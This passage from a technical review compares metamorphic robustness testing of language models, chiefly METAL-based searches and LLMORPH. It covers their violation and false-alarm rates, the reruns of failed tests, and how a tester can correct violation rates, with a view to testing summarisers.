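3. Keep the better groups, swap parts between them, and randomly add, delete or replace some edits.
4. Repeat for more than a thousand rounds.

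All four genetic algorithms found better groups than a random search. L33t spelling, random extra words and synonyms kept appearing in the best groups, for both tasks and both models. Only about a third of the relations the algorithms chose combined several edits, partly because those three worked so well alone and partly because the token objective favoured smaller groups.

Sentiment analysis and summarisation differed mainly in how hard the search was. For sentiment analysis, MOEA/D found the best individual groups but took 12 to 18 hours per run, compared with 3.5 to 6.4 hours for the other algorithms. For summarisation, MOEA/D took nearly ten times as long as the others.

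MOEA/D also covered the trade-off between cost and failures less well when the task was summarisation. On sentiment analysis it had matched or beaten a rival algorithm on a standard measure of coverage, but on summarisation the rival scored nearly twice as high. The difference between the algorithms on summarisation was statistically significant only with Llama. These results do not establish which task the models handled more robustly.

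A weakness of this kind of search is that it rewards false alarms as much as real faults, because both raise the violation rate. The only protection is the quality score, which relies on embeddings that can rate a text as nearly identical to the original even when a fact has changed. Synonyms and random words may be so successful partly because they change the meaning more often than the score detects. For instance, randomly inserting "nearly" before "voted to close" would mean that the library stays open.

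Hyun and colleagues now class removing sentences as an edit that changes the text's meaning, which suits summaries better than METAL's original choice. When a combination mixed edits that change meaning with edits that preserve it, they decided case by case whether the outputs should stay the same or differ, based on how similar the text was before and after. This method would probably misclassify a pair of edits that reversed the council's vote but kept nearly all the words.

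### LLMORPH: half a million tests, none of them on summaries

Cho and colleagues examined 1,024 papers, found 44 that defined metamorphic relations for language tasks, and catalogued 191 relations for 24 tasks from them. Researchers had used 17 of the 191 for summarisation, compared with 32 for sentiment analysis and 24 for translation. Not all of the 17 are sound. Under one of them, a summary should stay equivalent after a program replaces sentences in the document, even though METAL, the source of that relation, classes the edit as changing the meaning.

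They then built LLMORPH, which implements 36 of the relations, and used it to run about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. None of the tests involved summarisation.

The average violation rate was 18 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for GPT-4 to 21 per cent for Hermes 2. Rates varied much more between metamorphic relations, from 0 to 80 per cent. The highest rate came from swapping two names in a one-way relationship, such as parent and child, and checking whether the model named the opposite relationship.

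L33t spelling, which was very effective in the search by Hyun, Ali and Babar, caused violations in only 11 per cent of LLMORPH's tests. Synonyms caused them in 19 per cent and inserted words in 17 per cent, both close to the average. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 70B, so a change of models can't fully explain the difference. The studies also used different tasks and scoring, which may explain why the same edit was more effective in one than in the other.

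To find out how many violations were real, Cho and colleagues took three at random from each combination of model, task and relation, and divided them among three researchers. They judged 62 per cent of 967 violations to be real faults. (The paper also prints the number as 937.)

The commonest cause of false alarms was a faulty edit. One misspelling program turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which few readers could decipher. Faulty comparisons of outputs came next, and they depended heavily on the task:

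| Task | Form of the output | Violation rate | Share of false alarms due to the main problem in comparing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | One of three labels | 17% | None |
| Sentiment analysis | A number | 25% | Few |
| Question answering | Free text | 12% | 31% |
| Naming how two people or things are related | Free text | 32% | 24% |

With three fixed labels, the program only has to check whether two words are the same, so this comparison cannot go wrong. In question answering, the similarity score often failed to match two different wordings of "unknown". When the task was to name a relation, the model could give two different answers that were both correct. The 31 and 24 per cent include only these problems, and there were other comparison errors as well.

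Question answering, which produces free text, had the lowest violation rate of the four tasks in the table, so free text is not necessarily fragile in itself. In METAL, however, free-text tasks generally had higher violation rates than tasks that output labels.

Terragni (2026) concludes in *From Untestable to Testable* that the similarity score effectively becomes part of the test oracle. The thresholds in LLMORPH support this. The researchers adjusted them on preliminary data so that the program still caught 75 per cent of the real faults, and accepted missing the rest. A stricter threshold would have caught more faults and raised more false alarms, even though the models were the same.

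### Ten runs of every failed test

A violation could also happen by chance, so Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests nine times each, with the same edited texts. Counting the first run, 28 per cent failed all ten times, and 62 per cent failed at least six times. (The share of real faults is also 62 per cent, by coincidence.) Another 8 per cent never failed again. On average, a test failed again in about 60 per cent of its reruns.

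They concluded that most of the failures were not due to randomness. That is reasonable, but they did not rerun the roughly 460,000 tests that had passed. Some of those would surely have failed if rerun, so we don't know what the violation rate would have been if every test had been run ten times.

The hand-checked violations suggest that keeping only the failures that recur would not separate real faults from false alarms. Of the real faults, 21 per cent failed in all ten runs, compared with 23 per cent of the false alarms. False alarms from faulty edits were the most persistent, at 46 per cent, because the edited text is equally unreadable in every run. False alarms from comparing outputs recurred in all ten runs at most 11 per cent of the time, since a new run often produced a wording that the program could match.

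Rerunning a failed test is therefore a reasonable way to filter out comparison errors, but catching a faulty edit requires checking the edited text.

### What may carry over to summaries

No one has measured either framework's false-alarm rate on summaries, so any estimate has to be inferred from other tasks. Translation is probably the most similar, because a translation is also a longer text with many correct wordings. Cho and colleagues collected false-alarm rates from earlier studies. The highest rate in each study ranged from 22 to 57 per cent across eight studies of translation, and from 3 to 38 per cent across four studies of question answering.

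Comparison errors are probably more common for summaries than for short answers, because two good summaries can also include different facts. A five-sentence summary may contain ten things to match, rather than the one in a short answer such as "unknown".

Faulty edits might cause fewer false alarms in summarisation, though. An unreadable word can make a one-line question unanswerable, but in a 20-sentence article the same misspelling may fall in a sentence that the summary leaves out, and then it raises no alarm. A larger share of the false alarms would then come from the comparison, so better comparators would help a tester of summaries more than they would have helped LLMORPH, where most false alarms began with the edit.

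A third to a half of the alarms in an automatic test of summaries could plausibly be false. This is a guess based on other tasks and older models, so there is good reason to measure the share in each new test.

### Have later tools closed the gap?

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) list the same four built-in tasks and three models in *LLMORPH*, a separate paper about the tool. They report false-alarm rates from 0 to 70 per cent, depending on the relation and the task, so the average of 38 per cent includes some relations with almost no false alarms and others whose alarms are mostly false.

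In their example of a real fault, GPT-4o received a passage in which the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque. When asked which features glaciers form, it correctly answered "unknown", because the answer isn't in the passage. After the program inserted random spaces, GPT-4o answered "cirque".

A user can add summarisation to LLMORPH by writing an instruction for the new task, but comparing the outputs is harder. At the default threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.8, many summaries with wrong vote counts would pass. LLMORPH lets users replace this comparison with their own, and they should do so when testing summaries.

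Zheng and colleagues describe PromptOps, a framework with nine kinds of edit and a visual interface. Its preliminary evaluation used yes-or-no questions, so the task again produced labels rather than summaries. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed their answers after subtle edits, in some settings more than 30 per cent of the time. Both models are well behind today's best.

MetaRAG, another framework in their survey, is closer to a test of summaries because it checks answers that a system has written from retrieved documents. It splits each answer into single facts, rewrites each fact once with a synonym and once with an antonym, and checks both versions against the documents. If the documents support a fact, they should also support the synonym version and contradict the antonym version. The same steps could check a summary against its article, though they would test only whether the summary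 is faithful, not whether it changes when the article is edited.

Of these general frameworks, only METAL and the search developed from it tested summaries. The newest models in those tests were Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

### Correcting a violation rate

A tester who has checked some alarms by hand can estimate how often the relation really failed. Let a be the observed violation rate and p the share of the checked alarms that were real. The corrected rate is

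r = a × p

For LLMORPH, this gives 0.18 × 0.62, or about 11 per cent.

The 62 per cent figure is rough, because the researchers checked the same number of alarms for every combination of model, task and relation. A relation that raised thousands of alarms therefore counted no more than one that raised a handful. This may have skewed the figure, since the checked alarms were not typical of the rest. In the reruns, 28 per cent of all failed tests failed ten times out of ten, compared with only about 22 per cent of the hand-checked ones.

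An invented example with two relations shows how large the error can be:

| Relation | Violation rate | Share of alarms that are real | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 30% | 40% | 12.0% |
| Added web links | 6% | 90% | 5.4% |
| Average | 18% | 65% | 8.7% |

Multiplying the two averages would give 11.7 per cent instead of 8.7. The tester should either correct each relation separately before averaging or check a random sample of all the alarms.

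Suppose someone runs 1,000 tests of a summariser with a single relation and gets 240 alarms. They check 100 of the alarms at random and find that 55 are real. The corrected rate is 0.24 × 0.55, or 13.2 per cent. The margin of error on the 55 per cent is about 10 points either way, so the corrected rate is between 11 and 16 per cent.

This still leaves out the faults that the comparator missed. To include them, the tester also checks a sample of the tests that passed. If m is the share of these in which the relation had really failed, then

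r = a × p + (1 − a) × m

If 5 out of 100 checked passes hide a real failure, the corrected rate rises to 0.132 + 0.76 × 0.05, or 17 per cent. The second term could add between 1 and 9 points, because 5 in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 2 to 11 per cent. Missed faults are rarer than false alarms in this example, but there are three times as many passes as alarms, so checking only the alarms would make the corrected rate look more precise than it is.

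Whoever checks the alarms also has to decide what counts as a real one. A summary that invents a reason for the library's closure is faulty, but the model might have invented the same reason without the typo. To estimate the effect of the edit alone, the tester also has to calculate r for pairs of summaries of the unedited text and subtract it.

Terragni recommends a use that avoids much of this work. A team picks five to ten relations that suit its system, runs them whenever the model or the instruction changes, and checks whether the violation rate rises or falls. If the share of false alarms stays constant, a higher rate means more real failures, even if nobody knows exactly how many.

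A new model can change the share of alarms that are real, so the model with the lower violation rate may be the less robust one. Suppose the old summariser has a violation rate of 24 per cent, and 55 per cent of its alarms are real. Its replacement has a violation rate of 20 per cent, but 80 per cent of its alarms are real because it words its summaries more uniformly. Leaving missed faults aside, the corrected rates are 13.2 per cent for the old model and 16 per cent for the new one. A team that compared only the violation rates would install the less robust summariser.
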